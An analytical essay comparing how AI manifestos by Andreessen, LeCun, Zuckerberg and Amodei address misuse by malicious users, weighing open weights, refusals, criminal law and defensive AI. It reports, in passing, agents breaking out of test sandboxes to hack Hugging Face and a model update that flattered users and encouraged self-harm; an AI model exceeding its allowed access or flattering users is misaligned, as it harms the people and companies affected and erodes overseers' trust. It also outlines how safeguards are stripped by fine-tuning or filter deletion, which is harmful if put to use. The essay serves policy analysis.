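# How personal superintelligence manifestos treat misuse by their own users

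## What the manifestos promise and what to ask them about misuse

Personal superintelligence is Meta's name for an AI that exceeds human ability and pursues one person's goals. Since 2023, several technology leaders have promised something similar in essays and interviews that argue for a policy to achieve it. They include Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist; Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist; Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta; and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. If everyone gets such an AI, so do people who would use it to hurt others, and these four disagree about what should stop them.

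### The authors and their promise

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* came first. His investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published it in June 2023, and Fortune (2023) immediately called it a manifesto. Carrigan (2024), in *Marc Andreessen's vision of the digital daemon*, quotes its main promise to individuals, that every person will have an AI assistant that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, and infinitely helpful". Andreessen expects the market to bring this about, because companies earn most by selling to everybody.

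LeCun told TIME in a January 2024 interview that AI systems would become "human assistants who will be with us at all times", and that the world could not depend on closed, proprietary ones. Two months later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he objected to people who want to keep AI "under lock and key". He also thought that the language models of the day would not lead to human-level intelligence, so he expected very capable assistants to arrive later than Zuckerberg or Amodei did.

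In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short public letter dated July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg promised to bring personal superintelligence to everyone through products that already reach billions of people. In Meta's much longer *The Future is for Everyone*, dated August 10, 2026, he promised free versions for billions of users and an auction for those who want to buy more computing power.

Amodei fits the group least well. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, and wrote mostly about what those copies could do for medicine, poor countries and democratic government. The essay briefly mentions personal helpers, as an "AI coach" and as an adviser to dissidents "in everyone's pocket". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls a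 sequel, he wrote about a world in which everyone can rent such a genius. He welcomed the prospect, then discussed what malicious people would do with it. A statement on open-weights models followed on Anthropic's website in July 2026.

Each author had a financial or career stake in a particular way of distributing AI. LeCun's circumstances changed. The newspaper profile *Computer scientist Yann LeCun* describes him preparing to leave Meta and raising funds for a start-up.

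| Author | Texts | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) | Investor in AI start-ups |
| Yann LeCun | Interviews with TIME (January 2024) and the Lex Fridman Podcast (March 2024) | Researcher at Meta until late 2025 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025); *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026) | Distributor of consumer AI |
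| Dario Amodei | *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024); *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026); statement for Anthropic (July 2026) | Seller of hosted models |

These interests show which restrictions could cost each author money. Limits on who may use AI hurt a company that depends on reaching many people. A company that sells access to its own models might gain from limits on free ones, and Amodei reports that some people have accused Anthropic of wanting a ban for that reason, which he denies. These interests don't refute anyone's reasoning, though. Andreessen spends much of his essay on the motives of people who want to regulate AI, but he grants that their arguments deserve to be considered on their merits, as do his.

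### The user who wants to do harm

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. They admit that "harmful" is contentious and keep to cases that most people would recognise as such, such as fraud or the design of poisons.

A malicious user is a person or small group with ordinary access to an AI who uses it to harm others. A hostile state is a separate problem because it may be able to train its own models, in which case a consumer product's refusals wouldn't limit it. An AI that does harm on its own, without any user wanting it to, is a third problem.

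The promise of access for everyone makes malicious users hard to ignore. Nobody knows what fraction of users want to do serious harm, but if it were one in a million, a service with two billion users would have two thousand such people. Many of them would fail today because they lack the skills that a very capable assistant supplies.

That contribution is usually called uplift, meaning how much an AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with working without it. If someone has a 1% chance of success alone and a 3% chance with an AI, the uplift is two percentage points, or a tripling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a related term, marginal risk, as the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new model can give a novice a lot of uplift but add little marginal risk if an equally helpful model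 is already free to download.

### Two claims about defence

A common answer to the malicious user is that everyone else will have AI too. It can mean either of two things.

Symmetric defence is the claim that if attackers and defenders have the same AI, society will be at least as safe as before. Defender superiority is the claim that defenders will have more computing power or better models than attackers.

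Suppose a shop in a town starts selling a gadget that gives its user a master locksmith's knowledge of locks, and both householders and burglars buy it. Someone who believes in symmetric defence expects the town to be no less safe afterwards, because householders will use the gadget to find and replace their weak locks. This can work with everyone using the same gadget, but only if replacing a lock is easier than picking one and householders replace theirs before the burglars come.

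Someone who believes in defender superiority points instead to the police, who have fifty gadgets for each burglar's one, or a more advanced model. This advantage doesn't ensure that the town is safe, because if nobody has changed their locks, burglars can empty a house before the police arrive. A town can also be safe without better-equipped police if good locks are cheap and everyone fits them.

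Evidence for symmetric defence is not evidence for defender superiority, or vice versa. Symmetric defence depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack in some domain compared with how hard it is to defend, and that balance may differ between computer networks and infectious disease. Defender superiority depends on who holds the computing power and the best models, how long they keep the lead, and whether a lead of that size helps against the attack in question. The two claims are also in tension as advice on release. Symmetric defence calls for giving everyone the best model on the same day, which removes any lead defenders had in models, though not any lead in computing power. Zuckerberg makes both claims in *The Future is for Everyone*, a few pages apart.

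### Hosted models and open weights

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and users send it requests over the internet without ever holding the file. If a model has open weights, anyone can download the file, run it on their own machines and alter it. The manifestos usually call this "open source". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves that term for models whose other essential components, such as training data and code, are also free to use and modify. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of access, from systems that a company keeps for its own staff to releases of weights, data and code together. The important point on that spectrum for misuse is where people outside the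 developer get a copy of the weights.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists many ways a host can act after releasing a model: monitoring use, limiting the rate of use, spotting unusual activity, investigating abuse, updating safeguards, revoking a user's access and discontinuing the model. The developer has none of these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. OpenAI also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault,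 OpenAI could have released corrected weights and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have changed the copies people had already downloaded.

Release also weakens safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. These include refusals that the developer trains into the model and classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous outputs. A person who runs the model at home can leave the classifier out. Anderljung and Hazell note that deleting a few lines of code disabled the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Trained refusals take more work to remove, but a user can do it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples the user chooses. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning will undo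 any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has a better chance of surviving release, because the model never learns the material and a tamperer has less to recover. Results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and another in which a version of it did not work on gpt-oss. Tracing released models is harder still. Developers can embed identifying marks in a model to help investigators recognise its descendants, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) judges such marks harder to sustain in open weights than in hosted models, and they don't let developers retract a copy.

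Open weights also have advantages, since people can use the models privately, adapt them to neglected languages, audit them independently and avoid depending on a few companies. But hosting a model doesn't guarantee control over it. Users find prompts that get around refusals (jailbreaking), and a host that cuts off a user can't take back what the user has already learned. A host can also choose not to monitor use. Zuckerberg wants personal agents to have a private mode in which even Meta could not see a user's information. Meta could still withdraw such a model, but it would be much less able to notice misuse.

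### Places to stop misuse

Harm from AI misuse takes several steps, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse Chain. Someone acquires the AI and other means, the misuse reaches its victims, and society responds. One of their cases shows where such a chain can break. In 2021 two researchers reversed the setting that penalises toxicity in MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules. After a few hours on a 2015 laptop, it had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

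A developer can try to stop malicious imitators through the model itself. For example, a hosted version of the program could refuse to display compounds above some level of toxicity. The developer can also restrict access earlier, when deciding whether to release the model only to vetted laboratories, to the public through a hosted service, or to anyone through open weights. Neither measure would stop everyone in this case, since the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, but Anderljung and Hazell think it worth reducing the number of people who could do it.

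Someone with a list of toxic molecules still has to obtain ingredients and make the poison, so physical materials are another place to intervene. Companies that synthesise chemicals can screen their orders, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already restricts many precursors. If someone makes the poison anyway, defensive technology such as detectors or antidotes may limit the damage. Anderljung and Hazell expect little from this for chemical weapons, because there are so many ways to attack. They are more hopeful about software, where defenders can use the same tools as intruders to find flaws and then repair them. Finally, criminal law can punish attempts as well as completed attacks, but the threat of prison does less to deter an attacker who expects to die or never be found.

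These measures can complement one another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats trained refusals, access restrictions and stronger societal defences as separate layers against misuse. An author who gives up one layer has to rely more on the others.

Restrictions near the start of the chain also block people with good purposes, which later restrictions mostly avoid doing. Anderljung and Hazell propose weighing the harm a restriction prevents against the benefit it blocks by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuses divided by the total benefit from legitimate uses. The targetedness ratio is the share of misuses that a measure catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, adjusted for how strongly it affects each. Suppose a model has a million good uses for every misuse, and the misuse does 100,000 times as much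 harm as an average good use does good. The value ratio is then 0.1. A filter that stops 90% of misuses and wrongly stops 1% of good uses has a targetedness ratio of 90. The product is 9, so the filter prevents nine times as much harm as the benefit it blocks. If it wrongly stopped 20% of good uses, the product would fall to 0.45, and the filter would do more harm than it prevented. No one has firm figures for these ratios for a superintelligent assistant, and a good part of the disagreement among the four authors comes from their different guesses.

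### Five questions for each text

The manifestos differ in length and purpose, and some give misuse only a sentence or two. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Whom does the author count as a malicious user? Andreessen, for instance, names "criminals, terrorists, and hostile governments" together, although a measure that stops a thief may do nothing against a government.

2. Does the author grant that AI makes harm easier? The answer may be yes for future models and no for present ones, or yes for hacking and no for disease. It also depends on the comparison, since an AI may add a lot to what a person could do unaided and much less to what the person could do with a search engine.

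3. What does the author expect to stop the harm? The candidates are the model's refusals, the release decision, control of physical materials, defensive technology and criminal law. An author who relies on defensive technology may have symmetric defence in mind, or defender superiority, or both.

4. What must be true for that to work? Refusals work only if the user can't remove them. Criminal law needs an offender whom the police can catch or the threat of punishment can deter. A vaccine has to reach people before the disease does. Authors often leave such conditions unstated, and a reader has to supply them.

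5. What evidence would change the author's policy? Some evidence can arrive before a release, such as a test in which novices with the model do much better at a dangerous task than novices without it. Other evidence arrives only when somebody has attacked. An author who waits for an attack can still change course with a hosted model, but with open weights the lesson comes too late for the model that taught it.

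## Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023): criminal law and defensive AI

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen promises every person an AI assistant that will stay with them through life and maximise their outcomes. He says children will get AI tutors, and scientists, artists, chief executives and government officials will get similar partners. He sets no condition on who the user is or which outcomes they want.

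Most of the essay responds to fears about AI. Andreessen lists five risks and rejects four: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, or cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, and spends about a tenth of the essay on it.

### From "math and code" to police and defenders

Andreessen begins by arguing that AI is a tool, and that people can use tools for good or harm, as they use fire to cook food and to burn each other. He therefore accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments as well as everybody else. He doesn't estimate how large this uplift will be, or ask whether it will be larger for some crimes than for others.

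Andreessen rejects calls for governments to ban AI. He says a ban might work for plutonium, which is hard to come by, but AI is only "math and code". Anyone can learn to build it from free courses, books and videos, and open-source versions are multiplying. To stop this, a world government would have to monitor every computer and seize unauthorised GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. He thinks that much oppression would leave no society to protect.

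Instead of a ban, Andreessen therefore recommends that police and courts enforce existing criminal law and that the people whose job is to prevent harm use AI to do it. He thinks there is "no question" that a world full of AI would be much safer than today's if everyone now working towards a ban worked on defence instead, which is a stronger claim than symmetric defence requires.

### Whether AI is already everywhere

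The "math and code" argument conflates the knowledge of how to build AI, which was public in 2023, with the strongest models, which were not. Andreessen's own examples of state-of-the-art AI that anyone can use for free, Microsoft Bing and Google Bard, were both hosted models.

A reader of free textbooks also could not have trained a rival to the best models without a great many chips. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, published a few weeks after the essay, Andreessen joked about a hostile baby AI that can't take over the world because Nvidia has run out of chips to sell it. Perault (2025), writing for Andreessen's firm in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, complains that start-ups need "massive compute resources" to train a model. So AI does depend on a scarce physical material, at least for anyone building the best models.

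By 2026 the claim had become stronger. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts two million open models, many of which run on a laptop. Several companies that publish the best open models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, are mostly outside the US government's reach. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), also published by Andreessen's firm, reports that 80% of developers who build with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones.

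These figures are good evidence that no one can recall models that have already been released, but they don't show what to do about the next one. The count of two million doesn't measure what the models can do, and the most capable don't run on laptops. Kimi, which the Chinese company Moonshot had just released when the article appeared, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. A criminal with money could rent machines to run it, but only because Moonshot chose to publish the weights. Each such choice adds to what is freely available, and anyone setting a release policy has to judge the marginal risk of that addition.

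Chinese espionage is another reason Andreessen thinks secrecy is hopeless. When Stratechery's interviewer asked whether open source conflicted with his wish to beat China, he said he assumed that Chinese spies had penetrated all the AI labs and were getting a "nightly update on everything". He cited China's general record of stealing technology but gave no direct evidence about the labs. Even if he is right, a government that steals a model has every reason to keep it to itself, so the theft wouldn't give malicious users access to the model the way publishing the weights would.

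### The measures between a ban and nothing

Andreessen asks whether preventing AI-assisted crime would "mean banning AI", and answers that defensive AI is another way to prevent it. He doesn't discuss any measures in between, such as selling an AI to everyone but training it to refuse some requests, or testing each model before deciding whether to publish its weights. Some of this was already normal. Reporting on the essay, Fortune (2023) mentioned that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from answering prompts focused on hateful, violent or adult content.

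Many of Andreessen's critics held one of these intermediate positions. *Why AI may not save the World*, a forum reply, opposed a ban and asked for more safety research and for funding to go to companies that take safety seriously. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, also rejected a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Writing for Andreessen's firm, Ramaswamy and Perault later gave a reason for distrusting the middle ground. They warn against "bans in disguise", meaning rules that an open developer can't obey, such as a requirement to revoke licences when open-source licences are irrevocable. They also object to SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to protect models against certain kinds of misuse and modification, and to take reasonable care that a model's actions could be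 traced back to it. They quote Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, who said this was like asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, from another investment firm, Foundation Capital, similarly complains that Anthropic's proposals, which include mandatory safety testing before release, come close to a ban without using the word.

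This is a good argument against duties that begin after release, since a developer can't monitor or recall a copy on someone else's machine. But the developer of an open model can meet duties that end at release, because it can test the model or filter its training data as well as any other developer can. If a failed test blocks publication, the rule does ban open weights for that model, but the developer could still host it, and could still publish the weights of models that passed.

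Andreessen's essay, published by a16z, argues against safeguards in its discussion of the second risk, harmful content. He concedes that "there is no absolutist free speech position". Every country outlaws some content, and almost every society rejects child pornography and incitement to violence, so any platform that generates speech will have some restrictions. He worries that these restrictions will grow, because once a company has a system for blocking terrible content, government agencies and activist groups will press it to block whatever they dislike. He calls this slippery slope "an inevitability" and says he watched it happen to social media up close (he joined Facebook's board in 2008). He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything", so the same pressure would do more damage.

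That is a fairly strong reason to keep safeguards narrow, but a weaker reason to have none. The pressure he describes works on vague categories such as misinformation, which officials can stretch to cover opinions. They would find it harder to stretch a refusal to explain how to make nerve agents, although a badly designed refusal would frustrate many chemists. Fortune reported that he also praises Twitter and Substack as exceptions, so the growth of restrictions can't be entirely inevitable.

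### Whether existing criminal law suffices

Andreessen points out that hacking the Pentagon, stealing from a bank, creating a bioweapon and committing a terrorist act are already crimes. He knows of no proposed bad use of AI that is legal, and if someone finds one, legislators can ban it.

Relying on criminal law is sensible for a lot of misuse. A fraudster usually wants to keep the money and stay out of prison. Suppose a fraud would bring in $10,000 but carries a 20% chance of a punishment that the fraudster would pay $100,000 to avoid. The expected punishment is equivalent to losing $20,000, so the fraud isn't worth committing. If someone commits it anyway, a court can order repayment.

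The threat of punishment is less likely to deter attackers who expect to die, expect never to be found, or live where the police can't reach them. Andreessen also counts hostile governments among the bad actors, and prosecutors can't imprison a government. Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, say that the current wave of cyberattacks shows "absolutely no shortage" of people willing to tell an AI to create deadly pathogens. Willingness to hack is poor evidence of willingness to start a pandemic, but one person willing to start a pandemic may be enough to cause one.

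Even where the law deters most people, AI can increase the number of attacks by giving more people the skill to carry them out. Suppose 1,000 people would like to release a deadly germ, ten of them have the skill, and fear of prison stops nine of those ten, so one person attacks. Now an AI gives 500 of them the skill. If the law still deters nine in ten, 50 people attack, fifty times as many as before. A conviction also can't undo a pandemic in the way that repayment can partly undo a fraud.

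Andreessen says that preventing crimes should come before prosecuting them, and the police can arrest people for conspiracy or attempt, but only if they find out about the plot. Each member of a plot might expose it by talking or making a mistake. An open-weight model running at home could replace some of those members, and there would be no host to notice what the others asked it.

His firm, a16z, has since become less sure that the law is ready. Perault wrote that prosecutors may need technical training to build cases involving AI. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) advised the White House to enforce existing laws and identify any gaps. The firm's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, out by January 2026, asks Congress to give enforcement agencies enough money and staff and to have the Justice Department look for such gaps.

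These proposals still rest on the principle that governments should regulate the use of AI and leave its development alone. Perault compares AI to a hammer. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't dictate how companies make hammers. But governments do control who may have explosives and the ingredients of chemical weapons, because punishment after the event comes too late. Whether a model is more like a hammer or an explosive depends on what it can do, which someone has to test.

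### AI as a defensive tool

Andreessen's second measure is to use AI for defence. He writes that the capabilities that make AI dangerous in the hands of bad people also make it powerful in the hands of good ones, and he wants to use it in cyberdefence, in biological defence and in hunting terrorists. He doesn't claim that the defenders will have better models than the criminals. He does want the West to have better AI than China, but that would be an advantage over a rival state and doesn't address malicious users at home. Zuckerberg later made the balance between attackers and defenders a much larger part of his case.

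The one defence Andreessen describes is against fake people and fake videos. He proposes systems in which people verify themselves and real content with cryptographic signatures. To sign a video, its maker uses a program that computes a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with a secret key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file, and the check fails if a forger has changed even one frame.

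Cryptographic signatures would help a newspaper prove that a recording came from its reporter. They would not prove that the recording is true, since people can sign staged or AI-generated videos. They also don't identify fakes, because an unsigned video may be a forgery or a genuine one from a witness who didn't know about signatures. The public also needs a trustworthy way to learn whose key is whose, and has to check the signatures. Someone who publishes fake sexual images of a classmate can do harm even when every viewer knows they are fake.

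The example also favours defence, because a deception fails if its target doesn't believe it. An easy way to check what is real therefore removes much of the danger. Such a check wouldn't stop a virus, which can infect people whatever they believe. Andreessen lists biological defence but doesn't describe how it would work.

In his marginal notes on the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs asks who will build these defences. Governments usually handle biological defence and cyberdefence, and Andreessen wants governments to stay out of AI. Jacobs suspects that Andreessen welcomes a government that pays technology companies and objects only to one that regulates them. Andreessen's plan at the end of the essay answers the question of who will build the defences by proposing that governments "working in partnership with the private sector" use AI to maximise society's defences in each area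 of risk. But he names no agency, budget or deadline, and he doesn't ask anyone to wait for a defence before releasing a model that makes it necessary.

Jacobs also rejects the first step of the argument. He thinks that no technology is neutral, because each makes some actions easier than others, and he asks for "case-by-case thinking". This objection weakens Andreessen's case more than the remarks about his motives do. If AI helps attackers more than defenders in some domain, it is not reassuring that both sides have it.

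### Open source and the argument from many eyes

In the rest of the plan, Andreessen argues that large companies and start-ups should build AI as fast as they can, without government protection from competitors. He also argues that open-source AI should "freely proliferate", with "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". He repeated much of the plan in a written statement to a US Senate forum on October 24, 2023. He kept the calls for free proliferation and joint defensive work by government and industry, but softened the sentence about regulatory barriers.

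He also told the senators that open code is safer because so many people inspect it. Martin Casado, a partner at his firm, used almost the same words in a statement to a Senate forum that December. Casado (2023) writes in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* that thousands or even millions of people search open code for flaws, so they find and fix them quickly, while flaws in closed code may stay hidden for a long time.

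Andreessen explained the reasoning more fully to the economist Tyler Cowen in 2024, in an exchange that Cowen excerpted in *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event*. Andreessen argued that hiding code doesn't remove its flaws. Thieves can easily steal the code, for instance by paying a cleaner to plug a USB stick into a computer at night, and then they can find everything that is wrong with it. He thought it better to publish the code and build it to stay secure even when attackers can read it.

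How well this approach protects computer systems is an empirical question about cybersecurity. It doesn't fully address misuse, because it deals with flaws that let outsiders attack a program's users. A malicious user can misuse an AI that has no such flaws, for example by getting accurate, well-tested help with chemistry in order to poison someone.

The comparison with code is also loose, because programmers can read source code line by line but can't read a model's billions of numerical weights that way. Casado was wrong to tell the Senate that recent advances had "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reason. Researchers in 2023 could explain only small parts of what a large model does. Open weights are valuable because they let more people study a model and test its behaviour, but someone who finds that it helps poisoners can't make the poisoners install a corrected version.

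### The firm's position in 2025 and 2026

Andreessen's firm, a16z, has kept to his argument and stated parts of it more openly. In its legislative roadmap, the firm says AI lets people with minimal technical skills carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. In the same paragraph, it says AI "does not create net-new incremental risk" because it strengthens both attackers and defenders.

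The second claim doesn't follow. Suppose a power company faces ten serious attacks a year and 20% succeed, causing two breaches. AI then lets unskilled people join in, and the number of attacks rises to 100, while better defences cut the success rate to 5%. The company now suffers five breaches a year despite its better defences. To keep breaches at two, it would have to cut the success rate to 2%. The roadmap gives no reason to expect defences to improve by that much, or by any particular amount.

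It adds some measures that the 2023 essay lacked. The firm suggests that a federal office could test models for their usefulness in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, though it doesn't say what should happen to a model that proves useful. It also wants exceptions to antitrust law so that AI companies can tell each other about misuse by cybercriminals, which would help mainly with hosted models.

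Ramaswamy and Perault accepted in April 2026 that bad actors will "inevitably" misuse open source to cause harm. They want enforcers to pursue those people and don't want developers to be liable. In July the firm signed an open letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), along with Meta, Microsoft and others. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Their case is more careful than Andreessen's. He wanted no barriers at all, while the letter warns against "premature restrictions", which leaves room for later ones.

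None of these texts describes a result that would justify holding a model back. Andreessen told Stratechery that people can use technology to do "all kinds of bad things", and that society identifies those things and deals with the issues "as they emerge". Asked what would change his mind about the dangers of AI, he talked about an AI hiring a hitman to kill him, not about a person using AI to kill others. He is right that learning from experience has worked well with most inventions, but it worked because most early mistakes were small enough to survive and correct. The approach is much riskier if the first serious mistake could be a pandemic.

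By November 2026 Andreessen's firm was describing a cybersecurity emergency. EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz sees AI reviving an earlier era of cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the firm thinks AI is making attacks on software faster and cheaper. A few days earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz proposes AI cyber defense for critical US operators* (2026), the firm had proposed an AI-based defence plan, with company chiefs in charge, for the few hundred infrastructure operators and shared suppliers whose failure could spread across the country. Andreessen had called for this kind of major defensive effort in 2023, and attackers had also been getting better models in the three years since.

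## LeCun's claim that good AI will beat bad AI

Andreessen wanted defenders to use AI, but he never said their AI would be better than the criminals'. LeCun has said several times since 2023 that it would be, most memorably in the phrase "my good AI against your bad AI".

### Where the phrase comes from

LeCun made this claim in an interview that the journalist Billy Perrigo conducted for TIME on January 26, 2024, and that the magazine published in February. Perrigo asked about people who would misuse openly released models, and what would happen if AI strengthened attack more than defence. LeCun said society could either keep the technology secret and hope that bad people don't get it, or open it up as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He preferred the second strategy, in which "it's my good AI against your bad AI".

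Later in the interview, LeCun argued that AI systems won't try to take over, because people set their goals and nobody would build in a wish to dominate. Perrigo asked what would happen if someone who wanted to dominate did build it in. LeCun repeated the phrase and added that "smarter, good AIs" would take down the bad one, comparing this to what police and armies do. This exchange is more useful for judging his view of misuse, because the AI in Perrigo's question does what its owner wants. Perrigo called the exchange illuminating and reprinted it in his newsletter.

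LeCun had made the claim before. In June 2023, The Hub (2023) interviewed him ahead of the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. He agreed that bad actors were a legitimate concern, but said that society has had countermeasures against them since the invention of technology. He gave much the same answer in the debate, according to the forum summary *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. He returned to the claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 and again on June 23, 2026, at Open Source Week in New York. The United Nations has published an automatic transcript of the New York event.

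| Date | Source | Problem under discussion | What he expected | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | The Hub | People who want to do horrible things | Good people "will have more powerful AI" | Defender superiority |
| January 2024 | TIME | A human who gives an AI the goal of domination | "Smarter, good AIs" will take it down | Defender superiority |
| March 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast | A foreign government's AI propagandist | Each person's assistant will be "at least as smart" | Symmetric defence |
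| June 2026 | United Nations | AI that finds security flaws | Such systems contain "their own antidotes", and the good guys are smarter and more numerous | Both |

LeCun moves between the two claims without comment, although they need different support.

### What has to be true

LeCun doesn't fear a takeover by machines because he expects people to build AI systems that are subservient to them. But an AI that serves whoever sets its goals will also serve a murderer. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who argued against LeCun in the Munk Debate, told The Hub that many mass shooters, given a superintelligent AI that obeyed its owner completely, would probably tell it to kill as many people as possible. Obedience makes a malicious user more dangerous, so LeCun's argument depends on good AI beating bad AI to protect people from misuse.

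The same difficulty came up in October 2026, when Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test their agents, and said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That may be a fair criticism of the companies, but if an agent can break into a real company while following instructions, a criminal with access to a similar agent could deliberately tell it to do the same.

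LeCun next relies on good people being "considerably more numerous and well-funded". They surely are, but most of them don't work on stopping criminals. If a million people have the same AI and ten of them are criminals, the honest users outnumber the criminals by about 100,000 to one. But if the honest users use their AIs for homework and tax returns, the criminals meet no more resistance than before.

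LeCun's best example of good AI is content moderation. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, a town hall at Davos in January 2025, he said that AI systems automatically took down 20 to 25% of hate speech in late 2017 and 96% about five years later, although they probably removed a lot of acceptable posts too. This is evidence that defenders can use AI on a huge scale. But Meta owns the platform, sees every post and can delete any of them, and no one has that kind of control over copies of a downloaded model.

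LeCun expects the good side to have smarter systems because it has more people and money. Open release makes this harder, because good and bad users can download the same model. In his *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) to the US Senate Intelligence Committee, he offered one answer, which is that by open-sourcing current tools, Americans can improve the models faster than others, including potential adversaries, can obtain and build on them. This might work against a rival country that wants to build the next model, but perhaps not against a criminal, who may be content with the one already published.

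LeCun also told the Lex Fridman Podcast that breakthroughs spread very quickly. He said others reproduced AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, within three months. He meant to reassure listeners that no villain will get far ahead, but it also means defenders can't expect to stay far ahead. A lead in computing power might last longer, and Zuckerberg later relied on such a lead.

Finally, the good AIs have to find and stop the bad ones in time. LeCun explains how they could do this for propaganda and scams. He expects people to deal with the digital world through their AI assistants, so a propagandist's AI will have to talk to the assistant first. The assistant can reject the message before its owner sees it, as a spam filter does. This is the most plausible case of symmetric defence, because the defender's AI inspects the attack before it can do any harm.

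Other attacks don't have to pass such a checkpoint. Someone who plans a poisoning with a model on a home computer sends nothing to anyone else's assistant, and a good AI could take that model down only by breaking into the computer. LeCun describes the history of technology as a cat-and-mouse game in which people develop a countermeasure to each advance. That is often true, but people can get hurt before the countermeasure exists.

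### Police, armies and guns

Perrigo objected to the comparison with police and armies. He said they have a monopoly on the use of force, "which in a world of open ...".

LeCun replied that in the US "you can buy a gun anywhere". The police have a legal monopoly on force, he said, but a lot of people have "insanely powerful weapons". He is right that the two can coexist, because the monopoly is about who may lawfully use force, and American police and courts still function. Openly available AI wouldn't abolish law enforcement by itself.

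Perrigo then asked whether that was going well. LeCun answered that guns were a much bigger danger to people's lives in North America than AI. His answer largely concedes the critic's point. American police are better armed and better organised than any gunman, and most of the public is on their side, but gunmen still kill many people, often before the police arrive. Likewise, good AI could win every confrontation with bad AI and there could still be many victims. LeCun was also comparing guns with the AI of January 2024, and earlier in the interview he had said that "future systems are a different story".

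The gun analogy doesn't clearly favour open release either. Americans can buy rifles, but the law bars them from owning nuclear weapons and most military missiles, and those restrictions give the authorities part of their advantage. Treating AI like weapons might mean releasing moderately capable systems and withholding the strongest, which is close to the policy LeCun was arguing against.

LeCun ended the exchange by changing the test to whether there is a way for AI to go right, while acknowledging that there are millions of ways to build it that would be bad or dangerous. He often compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made extremely reliable over decades. The test makes sense there because an airline needs only one safe design. But a safe AI design doesn't remove the unsafe ones, and malicious users can choose any published model.

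### The danger he thinks is greater

LeCun accepts the risks of openness because he considers the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else", as he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He expects assistants to replace search engines and mediate nearly all the information people receive. He argues that no assistant can be neutral, because people disagree about what counts as bias. He therefore wants many different assistants, for the same reason that a democracy needs many newspapers.

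If the few organisations that can afford to train large models publish the weights, others can fine-tune them for their own language, politics or trade. One of LeCun's examples is a project to adapt Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to all 22 official languages of India. Another is a start-up that wants to give people in Senegal medical information in their local languages, because the country has very few doctors.

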